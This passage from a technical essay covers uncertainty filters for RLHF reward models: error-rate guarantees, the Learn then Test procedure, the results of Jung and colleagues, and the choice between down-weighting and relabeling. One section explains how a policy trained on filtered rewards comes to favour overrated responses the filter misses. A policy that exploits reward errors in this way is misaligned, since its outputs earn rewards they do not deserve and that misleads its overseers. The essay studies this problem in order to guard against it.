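Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, ran this kind of check on a filter for language models that judge pairs of responses. They collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 chat pairs and measured the share of annotators who agreed with the majority. It averaged 0.902 on the pairs the filter kept and 0.815 on those it discarded. With so few annotators, even coin flips would average about 0.7, so the difference is bigger than it looks. The difference in length between the two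 responses and their overlap in wording were almost the same for kept and discarded pairs. The filter was therefore at least partly detecting human disagreement, not just following length. Disagreement is a sensible reason to discard a pair, but this result is evidence about label noise rather than epistemic uncertainty.

### Methods that guarantee an error rate

The two-part test sets aside some of the labels for choosing a threshold. Other methods use the same data to choose the threshold and bound the error rate, so they must correct for having tried several thresholds.

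*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. It sorts the labeled examples by confidence and searches for the loosest threshold that meets the limit, halving the search range at each step. Each step computes the exact binomial bound, with the allowed chance of failure divided by the number of steps. With 1,250 pairs there are 11 steps, so a total failure chance of 5% leaves about 0.45% for each. The bound for 80 errors among 1,000 kept pairs then rises from 9.6% to 10.5%, so the filter from the example would fail.

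With 5,000 labeled images from CIFAR-10 and an error limit of 2%, their method kept 85% of the separate test images and misclassified 1.5% of those. They also compared two confidence scores, the classifier's highest predicted probability and the variation across dropout runs. The two did almost equally well on CIFAR images. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the error rate when the filter kept 60% of the images was 10% using the highest probability and more than 20% using dropout. This is another reason to test simple confidence first.

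*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the error rate above it exceeds the limit, and certifies the threshold if that hypothesis is rejected. One of its procedures needs no correction for the number of thresholds. It starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first one that fails. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time if each test has a 5% error level. The developer has to fix the order before seeing the labels.

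The drawback is that a few confident errors can end the search early. If the strictest threshold keeps 60 pairs and the limit is 10%, two errors stop it. With that limit, starting with fewer than 29 pairs is also a mistake, since they can't pass at the 95% level even with no errors.

*Learn then Test* can also handle several limits at once. For each threshold, the developer computes a p-value for each limit and uses the largest. For example, a threshold could pass only if the error rates in chat and in mathematics were both acceptable. The same approach works for filters with two thresholds, such as one for confidence and another for ensemble disagreement.

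These guarantees hold even if the uncertainty measure doesn't predict the reward model's errors. In that case, the method keeps few pairs or none, unless the reward model already meets the limit without a filter. The guarantees do assume that the labeled pairs and the future pairs are independent draws from the same distribution.

### Results on preference data

Jung and colleagues applied the fixed-order procedure to human preferences between summaries and between chatbot responses. Their judges were prompted language models, not trained reward models, but the statistical method is the same. The researchers allowed a 10% chance of failure, used 500 labeled pairs to set the thresholds, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of each dataset.

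Their system starts with a cheap judge and sends a pair to a stronger one only if the cheap judge is not confident enough. Each judge has its own threshold, tested only on the pairs that earlier judges declined, and the judges share the 10% between them. If even the last judge isn't confident, the system discards the pair. The table compares this system with simpler rules for GPT-4 alone:

| Method | Summaries: pairs kept | Summaries: splits with at least 90% agreement | Chat: pairs kept | Chat: splits with at least 85% agreement |
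|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence at least equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold that met the target on the 500 pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Several judges, with upper bounds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

In the third row, choosing the loosest threshold with an acceptable observed error rate failed about half the time, because the true rate is about as likely to be above the observed rate as below it. Using the upper bound instead fixed this. The second row shows that trusting a model's stated confidence is risky.

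The number of pairs the filter could keep depended on the confidence score. With the weakest judge, Mistral-7B, the loosest-threshold rule kept only 5.6% of summary pairs and no chat pairs. To improve the scores, Jung and colleagues showed each judge examples of one annotator's choices, repeated this for five annotators, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On one chat dataset, this raised GPT-4's AUROC for detecting its own errors from 0.642 to 0.723.

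Most of that gain may come from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating annotators. When the researchers gave the examples random labels, the AUROC was still 0.705, which preserved more than three-quarters of the improvement. On summaries, however, random labels raised the AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.734, while real labels raised it to 0.755. As with ensembles of reward models, the effect of averaging needs a separate control.

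They also tested a moderate distribution shift by setting the thresholds on responses from some chatbots and applying them to responses from others. For targets from 75% to 90%, the system still met its target in more than 90% of splits, though it kept fewer pairs. This is encouraging for a filter that will be used on new models, but none of those chatbots had been trained to earn high scores from the judges.

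### Why training breaks the guarantee

Training a policy on filtered rewards shifts its responses away from the distribution the developer tested. Overrated responses that the filter misses are likely to become more common, because they still earn high rewards while the ones it catches do not.

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 92% of the starting policy's responses deserve their reward of 0, and the other 8% deserve 0 but receive 3. The reward model is uncertain about most of the overrated responses, and the filter replaces their rewards with 0. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales. With β = 1, an unfiltered reward of 3 makes a response about 20 times as likely relative to the others:

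| Type of response | Starting policy | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly scored | 92% | 36% | 77% |
| Overrated, high uncertainty | 7% | 56% | 6% |
| Overrated, low uncertainty | 1% | 8% | 17% |

The filter cuts the total share of overrated responses after training from 64% to 23%. But among the responses it keeps, the overrated share rises from 1% to 18% during training. If the limit for that share were 10%, the filter would easily pass a test on the starting policy but exceed the limit by the end of training. The share of responses it discards falls slightly, from 7% to 6%, so monitoring that share would give no warning.

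Disagreement can't reveal errors that every ensemble member shares, so the policy is most likely to settle on those errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* acknowledges a related weakness in its own method, UARM. UARM calibrates its intervals on held-out data from the training distribution, and severe shift during optimization may make them unreliable.

Weighted conformal methods are meant to correct for a shift in the inputs by weighting each labeled example by its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. For language models, these weights can be computed from the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to each response. But the ratio for a long response is a product of many token ratios, so a few examples can end up with nearly all the weight.

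If the logarithm of this ratio is normally distributed and the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.5 per response, 1,000 weighted pairs carry about as much information as 135 unweighted ones. At a divergence of 2, they carry less information than a single unweighted pair. Weighting also can't help with responses that the starting policy practically never wrote. It is probably useful only for small policy changes, so larger ones need new labels.

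### Test again, and decide in advance when to stop

The developer should repeat the test on fresh pairs from the current policy at planned points during training, for example, each time the KL divergence from the last tested policy reaches a set value. Labeling a small sample of discarded pairs as well as the kept ones costs more, but it shows whether the filter still does better than discarding pairs at random.

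The rule for stopping use of a filter should differ from the rule for starting it. If every test had to produce an upper bound below 10%, a filter with a true error rate of 8% and 1,000 kept pairs would pass five tests in a row only about 17% of the time. A more practical rule is to stop when more than 100 of 1,000 kept pairs are wrong. This rule would stop a filter with a true error rate of 8% in about 1% of tests, and one with a rate of 12% in 97% of tests. However, a filter just above the limit could stay in use for a while. If errors are very harmful, the stricter rule may be better despite its false alarms.

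Developers should set this rule before training begins, because a developer whose promising policy fails the test will be tempted to loosen the limit, change the labels or blame an unlucky sample. The plan should also state what happens after a failure, such as returning to the last policy that passed and labeling more of its responses to retrain the reward model. A new reward model needs a new threshold and a new test.

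### Down-weighting uncertain rewards instead

A filter gives full weight to a pair just below the uncertainty threshold and discards one just above it. Down-weighting avoids this sharp cut-off by giving uncertain rewards less influence on training. If the uncertainties are accurate, down-weighting should waste less information, because most of the rankings a filter discards are usually correct.

But down-weighting needs more from the uncertainty estimate. A filter depends only on the order of the uncertainties, since the developer can set the threshold from labeled pairs. Weights also depend on their scale, which preference pairs alone may not determine. UARM, for example, multiplies the difference between each reward and the group's average by

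signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* calculates the noise variance as (w/1.645)², where w is the full width of a 90% interval. For a normal distribution, that width is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations, so the formula makes the variance four times too large. If a response's true noise variance equals the signal variance, its weight should be 0.5 but would be 0.2. The mistake would not affect a filter, because it doesn't change how responses rank by uncertainty.

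Down-weighting an inflated reward can also leave good answers with too little credit. In the earlier example, a padded answer had a reward of 20 and a good answer had a reward of 8. UARM gives the padded answer less weight but still compares all four responses with their average of 9. Suppose it gives the padded answer a weight of 0.1 and treats the other three rewards as exact. The padded answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, falls from 1.66 to 0.30. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.27, because the formula divides by a smaller standard deviation. Discarding the padded answer before taking the average would lower the average to 5.3 and give the good answer a positive advantage.

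A filter is also easier to validate than weights, because a developer can count the errors among the pairs it keeps. The closest equivalent for weights is an error rate in which each pair counts in proportion to its weight. The simple binomial bound doesn't apply to this weighted rate, but bootstrapping by prompt gives an approximate bound.

### Relabeling, and the trials so far

Relabeling keeps the uncertain pairs but has a person or a stronger judge rank them again. In the earlier example with 1,250 test pairs, suppose a judge relabels the 250 uncertain ones and gets 80% of them right. Its 50 errors, added to the 80 among the other 1,000 pairs, bring the error rate to 10.4%, which is over the 10% limit. Relabeled pairs therefore need their own test. Jung and colleagues' system handles this by letting the stronger judge decline pairs too.

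Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence aware Reward Model Refinement*, propose relabeling samples to improve reward models. Their method, UGDA, selects a few samples, relabels their rewards, trains the reward ensemble further on them and then retrains the policy. They report that this improves the policy and beats earlier methods without more human preference data.

If the new rewards are accurate, relabeling the selected samples has an advantage over filtering them out, because it corrects the reward model's mistakes instead of just avoiding them. But a better policy can be attributed to the selection rule only if relabeling the same number of random samples helps less.

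There is less evidence about filtering than about penalties. *RewardUQ* lists six earlier papers that penalize uncertain samples and two that filter them. In one of the two, Lou and colleagues' filtering experiment improved the policy but lacked the random and margin controls. They also found signs that a filter can be too strict. In their reinforcement learning experiment, thresholds of 10 and 30 did worse than 50, which they attribute to too few responses with acceptable uncertainty being left to learn from.

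The 2026 diffusion reward model comes closer to the test described here because its developers reported the share of pairs kept. But the error rate among the helpfulness pairs it kept was 11.9%, which would fail a 10% limit even before adding a margin for sampling error.
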